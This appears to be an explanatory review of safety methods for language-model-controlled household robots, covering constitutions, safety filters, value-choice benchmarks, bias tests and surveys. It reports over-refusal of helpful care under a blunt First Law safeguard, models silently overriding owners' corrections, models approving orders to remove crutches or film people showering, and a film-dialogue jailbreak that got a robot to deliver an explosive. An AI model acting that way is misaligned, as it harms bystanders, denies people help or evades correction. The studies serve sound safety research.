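Even in the failed runs, the robot had enough time to save at least one of the human stand-ins. Winfield (2014) explains in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot* that it sometimes started towards one, detected the danger to the other and changed course, and so reached neither in time. He and his colleagues had deliberately left out a rule for such ties, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should choose one. A reader of his blog pointed to Asimov's later novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot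 facing two equal harms chooses between them at random and sticks to its choice.

That would probably have prevented most of the 14 failures. It gives no reason to rescue one person rather than the other, but the original program had none either, and its choice depended on small differences in starting position and timing. A random choice at least gives an owner and her housemate the same chance. The experiment was also much simpler than a kitchen. A motion-tracking system supplied everyone's position, the researchers had told the robot where the hole was, and the program predicted only one kind of harm to the stand-ins, which was falling in.

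### Rules in ordinary language

Winfield and colleagues could put their rule into a few lines of code because they had expressed danger as a number. A rule about respecting other people's property is much harder to code. In 2009, roboticists objected that they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English. Language models have since removed that obstacle. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers put in the prompt of the model that plans the robot's actions.

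Google DeepMind used a hand-written constitution in AutoRT, a system that Michael Ahn and colleagues presented in 2024. One model described what a robot could see, and another proposed tasks and checked them against the constitution. Some of its rules were adapted from Asimov's laws, and others excluded tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Over seven months, AutoRT directed up to 20 robots at a time in office buildings and collected 77,000 trials. In addition to these rules, the robots stopped if the force on their joints became too high, and a supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight.

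Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, argue that a hand-written list of rules covers too few of the rare dangers. They had models write the rules instead, starting from ordinary pictures of homes and offices. For each picture, a vision-language model (VLM) proposed a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator added it to the picture. The VLM then invented situations for the new picture, wrote good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules to prevent the bad ones. A picture with an added chainsaw led to a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

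Many of the resulting rules overlapped, so a program merged them by adding a rule to the constitution only if the rule was not already covered and introduced no ethical conflict. A language model could then revise each rule by inventing a case in which the rule failed, amending it to handle that case, and repeating the process. For instance, a robot surgeon that followed the First Law literally might refuse to perform a life-saving operation because cutting a patient injures her. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

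The same process supplied questions for the ASIMOV benchmark, a test of semantic safety. Other questions came from injury reports by American emergency departments and from ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. Most of the questions ask whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. The validation set contains 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them. The alignment rate is how often the model's answer matches the human label.

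Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tested each in a normal mode and an adversarial mode, in which they prompted the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to follow its constitution strictly if it had one.

| Rules given to the model | Normal mode | Adversarial mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
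| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two modes. In normal mode, the same constitution improved the rate by only about four points. Part of that gain may come from the wording of the question. A model with a constitution was asked whether an instruction violated it, while the model without one was asked whether the instruction was undesirable, which the researchers acknowledge is more ambiguous. Choosing the best of 339 constitutions also favours those that happened to suit these questions.

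Long constitutions helped most when the model's own judgement was unreliable. In normal mode, the single rule "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, because a well-behaved model can work out the details. In adversarial mode, detailed rules did much better, because a model can check whether a robot has left a fenced area even if its judgement of harm is reversed. But the top constitution has about 298,000 characters, about as long as a short novel. Few owners would read it, and including it in every prompt slows the robot down.

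Models can also interpret plain-language rules oddly. In live video tests, a model with a constitution correctly allowed cutting a banana with a knife and objected to using the knife on a hand. On another occasion it objected to cutting the banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Another generated rule told robots not to touch door handles without adult supervision, which would be absurd in most homes but might suit a hospital.

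Sermanet and colleagues therefore want people to edit constitutions for each setting, so someone has to decide who may edit them. One generated constitution includes a rule to respect the privacy and property of others, which would protect the housemate, and a rule to follow instructions carefully, which might not. If only the owner can edit the constitution, she can delete the privacy rule.

The benchmark measures the model's judgement but not how the robot moves, so a robot whose model scores well can still act against its own plans or carry them out dangerously.

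According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), ASIMOV-2.0, a later version of the benchmark, added generated videos, better coverage of rare injuries and tasks about physical constraints. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) found that leading models handled images and video less well than text and had trouble keeping to the limits of a particular robot's body. Small models and those given little computing time usually did worse, which is a problem for robots that must react quickly.

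In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a robot's model refuses a risky action or asks a person for help, according to Digital Trends. IT Brief UK reports the company's claim that its latest planning model was its safest yet on ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark the company designed itself. *ARC* (2026) also objects that testing a model does not determine what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site.

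### Limits that a program enforces

A planning model can misinterpret a rule or fail to follow it. A safety filter, a separate program, checks each intended movement and changes any that would break a set limit. Many filters use a control barrier function, which measures how far the robot is from breaking the limit. Sinha and colleagues count these functions among the methods that give strong assurances of physical safety.

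Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people. If $d$ is its distance in metres from the nearest person, the barrier function is

$$h = d - 0.5$$

The robot keeps to the limit as long as $h$ is not negative. The filter controls how fast the margin may shrink:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h$$

With $\alpha$ set to 2 per second, the maximum approach speed is $2(d - 0.5)$. This limit is 1.0 metre per second at a distance of 1.0 metre, 0.2 metres per second at 0.6 metres, and zero at 0.5 metres. If the robot always approaches at the maximum speed, the distance remaining to the 0.5-metre limit halves about every 0.35 seconds and never reaches zero.

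The filter picks the permitted movement closest to the planner's command. If the planner commands 0.8 metres per second at a distance of 1.0 metre, the filter leaves the speed unchanged. At 0.7 metres, the filter reduces it to 0.4 metres per second. The robot therefore slows smoothly instead of braking hard at the boundary. Proving that the limit holds on a real machine also requires an accurate model of how the machine moves.

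The limit applies to the speed at which the gap closes, so the person's movement also matters. If the housemate is 0.6 metres away and walks towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second, the robot must back away at 0.3 metres per second or more. If the owner is also approaching from the other side, at the same distance and speed, the robot cannot back away from both people, so no movement satisfies both limits.

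Engineers often handle such cases by letting the filter exceed a limit but penalising it for doing so. Suppose the penalty is the square of the excess speed, and the robot has no other reason to move. If both people's limits carry the same penalty, the robot stays where it is. If the penalty is doubled for the owner's limit, the robot moves towards the housemate at 0.1 metres per second. A filter that seems to deal only with distances can therefore give one person priority over another.

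### Limits that depend on what things are

A distance limit is the same whether a robot is holding a sponge or a kitchen knife. In 2025, Lukas Brunke and colleagues published a filter that accounts for such differences. A language model uses a map of the objects in the room to infer which arrangements are unsafe, such as a cup of water above a laptop. Control barrier functions then keep the arm from creating those arrangements. They demonstrated the filter on a real arm in a kitchen. This arm could avoid the laptop from the start, unlike the one that had to learn about laptops from pushes.

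Some harms are hard to describe as positions. Kensuke Nakamura and colleagues (2025) used a learned world model to predict outcomes and trained a classifier to recognise failures among them. Their filter estimates whether the robot can still avoid a failure and intervenes before it is too late. In tests on a real arm, it kept the robot from spilling the contents of a bag. The filter works whether a trained model or a person using a remote is controlling the robot.

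Filters can also check whole plans. Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) had a protected language model apply general safety rules to the robot's current surroundings and translate them into logical constraints. A second program then changed the plan as little as possible to satisfy those constraints. When the researchers tricked the planning model into making dangerous plans, the filter reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without making the robot worse at carrying out safe plans.

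These results are encouraging, but the filter protects only against dangers that the language model identifies. If the model does not recognise the laptop, the barrier function has no limit to enforce. Sinha and colleagues point out that a filter for a general-purpose robot needs an understanding of safety as broad as the robot's range of tasks. The filter is also limited by what the robot can sense, so a robot without a sense of smell might serve spoiled milk. The filter could refer uncertain cases to a person, but too many referrals would overwhelm the people supervising the robot.

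### What limits cost a person who needs touching

A robot that must stay half a metre from everyone cannot help someone out of bed. AutoRT excluded all tasks that involve people, which was sensible for collecting data in offices but would rule out most of a care robot's work.

Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, measured how much a safeguard against harmful contact also prevents helpful contact. They showed three vision-language models pictures of a scene and asked for the forces and twists a robot arm should apply. The helpful tasks were setting a dislocated wrist, making the first cut in stomach surgery and massaging a neck. The harmful ones were breaking a wrist, stabbing a man and strangling someone. Half of the 1,800 requests included a safeguard that quoted Asimov's First Law and included an instruction to provide no force if the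 action might violate it.

In a second test of 360 requests, the models had to choose how tightly a gripper should squeeze. This test replaced the surgery and the stabbing with gentler tasks, such as feeling a swollen wrist for fractures.

| Share of requests for which the model supplied force | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pushes and twists | 53% | 19% |
| Helpful pushes and twists | 50% | 38% |
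| Harmful grasps | 67% | 1.7% |
| Helpful grasps | 91% | 45% |

The safeguard reduced harm more than help in both tests, but the loss of help was large and varied greatly between models. For helpful grasps, GPT-4.1 Mini still supplied force every time, while the rate fell from 99% to 35% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 73% to zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Whether the loss is acceptable depends partly on how common each kind of request is. If a care robot received 1,000 helpful requests for every harmful one, the grasp figures imply that it would miss about 700 helpful grasps for each harmful grasp it prevented. Preventing a strangling could be worth even that, but the people who need care would go without that help.

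The study is limited because no robot touched anyone, and a plan for pushes and twists counted as helpful if its force exceeded a fixed threshold, whether or not it would have helped the patient. The models date from early 2025. The safeguard was a deliberately simple instruction to stop if the model might be violating the First Law, which covers almost any firm contact with a body. The results show that a blunt rule blocks useful care, but other safeguards may not.

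Xie and colleagues consider the problem most pressing in the night-time care of elderly people, where moving or massaging a wrist or neck is common and carers are scarce. They reject the idea that robots should develop without safeguards, but argue that robots must sometimes exceed their safety thresholds to learn skilled contact. That is hard to accept if the robot is practising on a frail patient. It could learn much of the skill on a dummy or on informed volunteers, then work within a force limit set for each patient.

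### Layers, and the choices they leave open

A force limit that suits a massage would be wrong for a robot passing a stranger in the corridor. In *Beyond alignment*, published in *Science Robotics*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that robots need layered safeguards that take account of context, because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions. Scheffler describes one of their examples on the University of Pennsylvania's news site, in which researchers presented instructions as film dialogue and got a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device.

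Some researchers argue that alignment research has concentrated on chatbots, and that training a model to refuse bad requests is not enough once the model controls a robot. A household robot might have a constitution for its planning model, a separate check on each plan, and a filter that limits speed and force.

Safety layers work best if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each missed 10% of dangers independently, only one danger in 1,000 would get past all of them. But if they all depend on the same camera, all three will miss a child hidden behind a door. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that checks instructions before they reach the robot's body. They tested a second model on seven dangerous driving commands, and it caught all seven when given a suitable constitution, but they did not build the full system.

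The case for layers is strong where people broadly agree on what counts as harm, as with explosives and collisions. Context is harder to handle when the parties disagree about it. For example, someone must still decide whether the kitchen is private for the housemate or the owner may film there, and an extra layer only enforces that decision.

Layers also don't choose between permitted actions. Once the household has ruled out the option of recording everywhere, a filter allows both recording at the door, which the owner prefers, and not recording, which suits the other two. The filter changes only forbidden movements, so the household still has to agree on a rule for choosing between the permitted actions.

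Without such a rule, other parts of the machine objective determine whom the robot helps. A robot scored on items cleared per hour will tend to help the person whose request takes less time. If the planning model makes the choice, the outcome depends on value preferences the model acquired in training, which its makers may discover only by testing it.

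## Tests of the AI models that choose a robot's actions

When a household's rules allow several actions, the planning model chooses among them according to tendencies it acquired in training. Researchers can study those tendencies without a robot by showing or describing a situation to the model, listing the actions the robot could take, and recording which one the model selects. These tests can cover thousands of situations, including some too dangerous or too private to stage, but no robot carries out the chosen action.

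### Scenes with more than one defensible action

Most tests of household robots measure whether the robot completes its task. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduces a test called RobotValues, built from situations in which people could reasonably disagree about what the robot should do next. In one, water has spilled in a hallway and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop the floor so that nobody slips, or try to comfort her. In another, a robot clearing out a storage area finds the owner absorbed in a box of mementos and has to decide whether to keep taking things away.

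Collecting thousands of scenes from real homes would have invaded people's privacy, so Han and colleagues generated them. Each scene started from the profile of a respondent to the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and circumstances. One profile described a 53-year-old married woman in a Libyan city who works part-time and lives with an in-law. The researchers added a room and a time of day, and a language model wrote a scene to fit. The model then proposed 17 actions for the robot, each meant to serve a different value.

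To label the actions, a language model wrote what each person in the scene might think of each action. From these reactions, a model extracted the value that the action put first, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence". An image generator then drew the scene from the robot's point of view. Another model discarded implausible scenes and reckless actions and merged near-identical actions. One of the researchers then spent about 30 hours looking through the remaining pictures. Of 16,000 planned scenes, 8,707 remained, with a total of 59,612 actions, just under seven per scene.

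For their main tests, Han and colleagues sorted the labels into ten norms for household robots. These include safety, privacy, efficiency, following the owner's commands, and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing). Each action received only one norm, although many actions serve several. For example, mopping the hallway protects the woman and finishes a chore.

The people in these scenes and their opinions are invented. Two of the researchers judged about a hundred samples from each main stage themselves. They mostly agreed with the automatic filter on single criteria, such as whether an action was feasible. Agreement on whether a written scene passed all the criteria together was only 0.68, where 1 is perfect, so the set probably contains some scenes that a person would have rejected. About 61% of the pictures show just one person, so many of the conflicts may be between two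 things that matter to the same person rather than between an owner and her housemate.

### What the models select by default

Han and colleagues gave the scenes to ten vision-language models (VLMs) that roboticists use, and asked each for the most appropriate action. They repeated every question five times with the options in a different order. They turned the choices into a score for each norm using the Bradley-Terry model, which is also used in learning from people's comparisons.

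Across many models, safety and accommodation scored high, while privacy and the safeguarding of sensitive information scored low. A robot with these tendencies might keep tidying a room while a housemate is getting dressed there, because finishing the job suits the owner's routine.

Han and colleagues find the low privacy scores worrying because other studies have found that privacy affects whether people are willing to have such robots around. It is hard to say whether the scores are too low, because they don't account for how much was at stake in each scene, and a wet floor may well deserve attention before an open letter does. Judging the models would require knowing what people would choose in the same scenes, but the labels record only which value each action serves.

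Trained tendencies can also favour some people over others. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested this with a method from robotics called SayCan. The robot has a fixed list of actions, each with a short description $l$. Given an instruction $i$ and the robot's current state $s$, it takes the action with the highest value of

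$$p(\text{success} \mid s, l) \times p(l \mid i)$$

The first factor is the chance that the robot can carry out the action. The second is the probability a language model assigns to the action's description as a continuation of the instruction. If the model assigns 0.5 to "fetch the cloth" and 0.3 to "fetch the mop", but the robot can pick up the cloth 40% of the time and the mop 90% of the time, the products are 0.20 and 0.27, so the robot fetches the mop.

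Azeem and colleagues assumed that the robot always succeeds, so only the language model affected the results. They wrote unfinished sentences about a robot's options. In one, a robot about to meet a German can stand close, at a moderate distance or far away. They varied the description of the person by gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age, and compared the probabilities that the models gave to the possible endings. The models, both several generations old, were GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and Mistral 7B v0.1, a small model that runs on a local computer.

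| Robot's decision | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Show disgust or fear on its face | Nobody | Disgust at Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people, fear at Arabs |
| Show sadness | Palestinian, blind, mute and paralysed people, amputees | Paralysed, old and elderly people |
| Expect a dirty office (probability above 0.5) | "Gypsy" people, people with ADHD, children, teenagers, the young | Black people |
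| Rate as a high security risk (probability about 0.5 or more) | Iraqis | Palestinian, Muslim, Jewish, Black, Arab and deaf people, among others |

GPT-3.5 also assigned low trust to blind, mute, paralysed and "Gypsy" people as partners in factory work. It predicted a dirty room for a "Gypsy" person but not for a Romani person. Both words refer to the same people, so the model seems to have learned the contempt often associated with "Gypsy". When setting priorities for a rescue robot, GPT-3.5 instead gave low priority to people described as white, able-bodied or cisgender. Azeem and colleagues regard this as mostly positive because disasters tend to hit marginalised groups harder.

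GPT-3.5 rarely gave an insulting answer, but it was very confident when it did, and its insults were concentrated on a few groups. Mistral spread its harmful answers more evenly, but it still gave the average person a 40% chance of being a high security risk. Some of Mistral's rankings also depend on small differences. It put the probability of low trust at about 0.35 for almost everyone, barely above the one third expected from random guessing among three answers, so slightly different wording might have changed who was ranked as untrustworthy.

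Azeem and colleagues included decisions that no robot should base on identity, to see what would happen if a designer allowed it. The models had to pick one of the listed endings and could not answer that religion has nothing to do with how far away to stand. A real robot would need to know a person's religion or diagnosis to treat them differently because of it, though it could learn this in conversation or guess it from a camera image. The associations in its language model would then act like the weights in a sum of several people's payoffs, except that nobody would have chosen them.

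### Telling a model which value to put first

An owner who dislikes her robot's priorities would probably start by telling it to change them. Han and colleagues tested whether this works by naming one of the ten norms and asking the models to choose an action that put it first. They counted any action labeled with that norm as correct.

The models chose a correct action 65% to 80% of the time when asked to follow the norm they had favoured by default, but only 13% to 25% of the time when the request conflicted with that default. Random choice would have been correct in about 20% of the conflicting cases, and six of the ten models did worse than that.

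Comparing the models with chance makes them look less responsive to instructions than they were. A model that always repeated its default, whatever the request, would get every matching case right and every conflicting case wrong. The table adds a third imaginary model, which repeats its default 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random.

| Behaviour | Request matches default | Request conflicts with default |
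|---|---|---|
| Always repeats its default | 100% | 0% |
| Picks at random | 35% | 20% |
| Repeats its default 60% of the time, otherwise random | 74% | 8% |
| Average of the ten models | 74% | 19% |

The real models followed conflicting requests about twice as often as this imaginary model. This rough calculation suggests that the instruction had some effect, but far too little for an owner to rely on.

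Failure to recognise which value each action served explains only part of the problem. Han and colleagues also asked the models to name the value behind each action. The models did better where they named it correctly, but they still followed a conflicting request only 16% to 29% of the time.

Every model did somewhat better in the conflicting cases when the researchers replaced the broad norm with the more specific original label, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence" instead of "accommodation". The best model reached 31%. Part of the original failure may therefore come from sorting actions into ten broad groups. For example, if a model told to put consideration first chooses to mop the hallway for the crying woman's sake, its choice is wrong according to the labels but may still be reasonable.

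Training had a much larger effect. Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models, which has about 2 billion adjustable numbers, on 70% of the scenes and tested it on scenes it had not seen. Its accuracy in conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. Even a small model can therefore learn to follow such requests, although it may partly have learned how the labelling model tends to label, because the same process produced the training and test scenes. On a separate text-only test of whether it would pick answers that express a requested value, its accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 53.5%.

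The ten models were openly available, and those whose names give a size have 2 to 8 billion parameters. Han and colleagues left out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and also Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which would have cost too much to run on so many images. Larger models may do better. In both families where the researchers tested two sizes, the larger model followed more of the conflicting requests (18% against 13% in one, 25% against 17% in the other). Google DeepMind has tested newer models on its ASIMOV benchmark, but that mainly measures whether a model recognises danger, rather than how it chooses between several acceptable actions.

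### Whether resistance is a fault

A model that ignores a request to put something else before safety could be doing what its makers intended. If the owner tells the robot to put efficiency first and it still stops to mop up the water, it may prevent someone from slipping and breaking a hip. Owners in a hurry often give careless instructions, so makers have good reason to want a model that keeps putting safety first despite them.

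This defence does not fit RobotValues very well, because the filter had already removed actions that ignored a major danger. A robot told to put the crying woman's feelings first could have comforted her, and somebody could have mopped the floor two minutes later. Following the request would have meant accepting a different priority, which people are entitled to ask for in their own homes.

The models also give privacy a low priority by default. If the housemate asks the robot to put privacy first and the model has favoured something else, the same resistance to change works against him. A useful safeguard would prevent him from lowering the priority of safety but let him decide whether the robot tidies the bedroom now or later. Han and colleagues' accuracy figures combine all ten norms, so they don't show whether the models were any more resistant to change on safety than on efficiency.

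How a model resists also matters. A robot that answers "I'll mop first, because you could slip" gives the woman a reason and a chance to object. The models in this test just selected another action. People might not notice that such a robot had ignored their correction until it had finished, which makes it much less corrigible than one that openly refuses.

The trained model has the opposite weakness. The ten norms include loyalty, defined as maximising the owner's interests. A model that follows whichever norm it is given might put the owner's interests before her housemate's privacy as readily as the reverse, so it matters more who is allowed to steer a model when it is easier to steer. It seems safer to use something outside the model, such as a safety filter, to enforce the few rules that no user should be able to change, and to train the model to follow people's wishes about the rest.

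### Orders to harm someone else

Azeem and colleagues also gave language models open-ended requests for a robot to do dangerous, violent or illegal things. The study appeared in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, and Lindahl (2025) later described the results on Carnegie Mellon University's website. The researchers based the harmful requests on earlier research and on FBI reports about abuse through technology, such as stalking with tracking tags and spy cameras. They set the requests in everyday situations, such as a robot helping in a kitchen or assisting an older adult at home. Some requests stated the harm openly, and others only implied it.

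Every model approved at least one order that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who depend on these aids compare that to having a leg broken. Several models also rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife, photograph someone in the shower without consent, or steal credit card details.

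A model might call a theft "feasible" only because a robot arm could pick up a card, which does not imply that the theft is "acceptable". In a robot, though, the difference may not matter much. If the software uses the model's answer to decide whether to go ahead, the robot will take the card even if the answer was based only on whether the arm could reach it.

The researchers consider a system that fails any safety test unsafe to use until its makers have found and fixed the cause. A model that approves one bad order in a hundred therefore fails, just like a model that approves ninety. This standard would be harsh for a chatbot, but it is easier to defend for a robot that can reach a person's wheelchair. Lindahl reports that the researchers want independent safety certification, as in aviation or medicine, and warn against letting a language model be the only system in control of a robot.

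One member of a household could use several of these orders against another. The person with the app could send the robot to photograph a housemate in the bathroom, or have it move a partner's crutches out of reach. Azeem and colleagues cite earlier work on how an abuser could use a robot to watch or threaten someone from a distance, or could damage the robot because the victim has grown fond of it. Better refusals would help prevent the watching and threats, but not the damage to the robot.

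A robot that obeys an order to take away someone's crutches may be perfectly aligned with both the instruction and the intention behind it. Some engineers would even call it value-aligned. Azeem and colleagues cite the safety researcher Khlaaf, who uses that term for a system that meets its intended goals and warns that such a system need not be safe. The person on crutches did not give the order, so a robot that considers only whether it has correctly understood the person who did has no reason to refuse.

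The study also covered misstatements, in which someone gives a wrong instruction by accident. Azeem and colleagues give the example of a robot that contaminates food-processing machinery because someone misstated its instructions. They compare this with a fatal runway collision at Los Angeles airport in 1991, which was partly caused by a lapse of awareness during the handover of information. To prevent such harm, the robot would have to notice that the instruction makes no sense and check it, because refusing malicious requests would not catch an accidental error.

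Who gives an order may also affect whether a model helps. *Large language models' complicit responses to illicit instructions across socio-legal contexts* reports that language models were more likely to assist with illegal requests from some groups of users, including people in less prestigious jobs and people without a religion. The study used only text, but if the pattern carried over to robots, a robot could obey one housemate and refuse the same order from another. Hostile prompting can also get models to follow harmful orders that they refuse when people state them plainly.

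The discrimination results and the harmful orders come from a study that first appeared in 2024, and newer planning models may well refuse more of these requests. A robot maker can check this fairly easily by running the same requests on the model it plans to use. It would need to repeat the test after every update, because changing the model can change the answers without visibly changing the robot.

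### Comply, refuse or ask

A robot that refuses too readily is also a problem, since owners will stop using a robot that refuses harmless tasks such as boiling an egg. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) built a simulation, the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, to measure both obeying when the robot should refuse and refusing when it should obey. The simulation trains small programs by trial and error and does not use language models, so it tests rules for refusing, not what any commercial planning model would do.

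At each step, a simulated person gives an order of uncertain risk. The robot can comply, ask for clarification, propose something else, or refuse in one of four ways. It can refuse without a reason, with a neutral explanation, with an expression of concern, or with an offer of a safer alternative. It receives an estimate of the risk, which is the true risk plus random noise, along with the person's current trust and mood.

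Each time the robot asks for clarification, the noise in its risk estimate halves. Suppose an order has a true risk of 0.4, the robot refuses anything it estimates above 0.5, and the noise starts with a standard deviation of 0.2. The robot would wrongly refuse the order 31% of the time without asking, 16% after one question, and about 2% after two. Each question carries a small penalty, so the robot has to learn when asking is worth the interruption.

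The robot's reward rises as it makes progress on the task and falls steeply when an order leads to harm. Smaller terms penalise refusals and questions, but reward explanations and refusals of risky orders. Another term penalises the robot if the person trusts it too little or too much. Kuzmenko and Shvai put the right level of trust at about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers trained four versions of the model. One had a memory of earlier steps, another had an action mask that removed the option of complying when the risk was high, and a third had a penalty for violations, like the one used in safety training for VLAs. The researchers tested each version with the kinds of people it had encountered in training, then ran a stress test with new kinds of people and added disturbances, such as noisier risk estimates or a more distrustful user.

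| Version | Harmful compliance, familiar people | Harmful compliance, stress test | Refusals per episode, familiar people | Refusals per episode, stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7% | 9.9% | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| With memory | 1.9% | 11.4% | 16.6 | 25.5 |
| With action mask | 1.3% | 8.3% | 15.6 | 31.2 |
| With a price on violations | 1.5% | 8.9% | 16.9 | 30.1 |

By comparison, the rate was 70% for a robot that always obeyed and 26% for one that refused everything above a fixed estimate of risk. According to the paper's summary, the action mask eliminates unsafe compliance, but in the paper's own results the masked robot still caused harm on 1.3% of risky orders, and on 8.3% in the stress test.

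Even these rates leave out some bad decisions, because they count a risky order only if the robot obeyed it and harm followed. If a robot carried boiling oil past a child and happened not to spill it, the rates would not include that decision. For the same reason, the robot that obeyed every order scored 70% rather than 100%.

Removing the robot's options to ask questions and propose an alternative worsened the results most. With familiar people, harmful compliance in the standard version rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. A combined score for refusing every order the robot should refuse and no others, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.81 to 0.46. Hiding the person's mood from the robot had a smaller effect. These results support giving robots more choices than obeying or refusing, but the benefit of asking depends on the simulation's assumption that people's answers always make the risk clearer.

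The treatment of trust is less convincing. The threshold for refusing depends on how the person feels:

$$\tau = 0.5 + c_1(1 - \text{trust}) + c_2(1 - \text{mood})$$

With both coefficients at 0.2, the threshold is 0.54 for a trusting, cheerful person (0.9 on each scale) and 0.78 for a distrustful person in a poor mood (0.2 for trust and 0.4 for mood). Kuzmenko and Shvai write that low trust makes the robot more inclined to refuse. But under their simple rules, a robot refuses an order when the order's risk is above the threshold. With the formula as printed, it would refuse an order with a risk of 0.7 from the cheerful person and carry it out for the distrustful one. The same threshold determines whether a refusal counts as justified, so whether the robot should carry boiling oil past a child would depend partly on the mood of the person who asked.

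Familiar people's average trust in the trained robots also ended up at 0.94 to 0.99, far above the 0.7 that the researchers consider balanced. In the stress test, that average dropped to between 0.46 and 0.58.

Kuzmenko and Shvai based the simulated trust on a survey of 54 people, most of them young and living in Ukraine. They read ten short scenes in which someone gives a robot a risky order. In one scene, a supervisor wants the robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. Participants rated their trust in the robots on a seven-point scale. Robots that obeyed averaged 2.8, robots that refused with concern averaged 6.1, and robots that refused and offered an alternative averaged 6.2.

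All ten orders were clearly risky, so the ratings don't show how people react when a robot refuses a harmless one. The participants were also onlookers. The supervisor may trust the robot less after it refuses an order, and so may an owner after it refuses to film her housemate. The simulation includes only one person, who gives the orders and whose trust the robot is trying to keep.

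## Experiments and surveys on what people want from robots

Han and colleagues recorded what models choose in household scenes, but not what people would choose. The ten norms they used, such as safety, privacy and loyalty to the owner, come from an earlier survey, *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019). Li, Milani and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States and 435 in China through online platforms and described to them 15 situations in which two or three norms conflicted. Participants rated each of the robot's options from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so they could approve of two incompatible actions.

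### Which norm gives way at home

Li and colleagues published results for six of the situations. These are average ratings from five of them:

| Situation | What the robot does | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person comes towards it on the wrong side of a hallway | Keeps to its side | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| | Moves over to accommodate the person | 5.61 | 4.64 |
| Someone asks its opinion of an outfit | Answers honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
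| | Answers tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| An emergency arises while the owner is in the bathroom | Enters at once | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knocks first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| It works out that a dinner guest may be allergic to a dish | Interrupts to tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Does nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| It lacks payment details for a grocery order | Asks the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Looks them up in past purchases | 3.72 | 4.47 |

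Participants from the two countries preferred different actions in the bathroom and outfit cases. Participants were also more willing to have the robot barge in for a fire than for a burst pipe. Chinese participants rated honesty about an outfit at 5.61 when the robot spoke to a stranger, but 4.16 when it spoke to its owner. A robot with one fixed ranking of honesty and tact would therefore get some of these cases wrong even within one country.

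The two groups differed most over the allergic guest. In both countries the favourite option was for the robot to tell only the owner, but Chinese participants objected far less to the robot doing nothing. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because food allergies are rarer in Asia and people there take them less seriously. If so, the groups disagreed about how dangerous the dish was, but may still have agreed that safety matters more than politeness.

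Some of the other differences may have little to do with culture. The American participants were ten years older on average. The Chinese averages are closer to the middle of the scale in most rows, which could reflect a habit of giving moderate answers. That habit would not explain why the preferred action changed.

Nationality is a poor guide to what any one person wants. Individual ratings varied so widely that, if they were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen American would give a higher rating to entering the bathroom at once than a randomly chosen Chinese participant would only about 61% of the time. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) cites similar evidence that people's own cultural values predict their social inclusion of robots better than their nationality does. Manufacturers would probably do better to ask each household what it wants than to ship one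 setting per country.

In the sixth situation, the robot has witnessed an accident for which its owner may be responsible, and a third party is investigating. Participants rated handing over evidence only if the owner says so at 5.40, always telling the truth at 4.71, and handing over evidence only if it favours the owner at 3.95. Americans rated always telling the truth at 4.70 when the owner was not responsible and 3.99 when the owner was. Everyone in this survey imagined owning the robot, and the person hurt in the accident might have rated the options very differently.

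*How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people online in Germany and Japan about encountering cleaning robots as bystanders in public places. Germans were more accepting of the robots' presence. Trust and social norms were the strongest predictors of acceptance in both countries, but usefulness directly predicted it only among Germans. Telling Japanese passers-by how much cleaning a robot does may therefore do little to reassure them.

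People also judge robots by different standards from humans. In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues ran two online experiments with 316 people about a runaway train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards one. Participants more strongly expected a robot than a human to divert the train, and they blamed a robot more than a human for doing nothing. So a designer who copies the rules people apply to each other may build a robot that people blame. It isn't clear that the same preference for sacrificing one person's interests would appear in less extreme situations at home.

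### How a robot refuses

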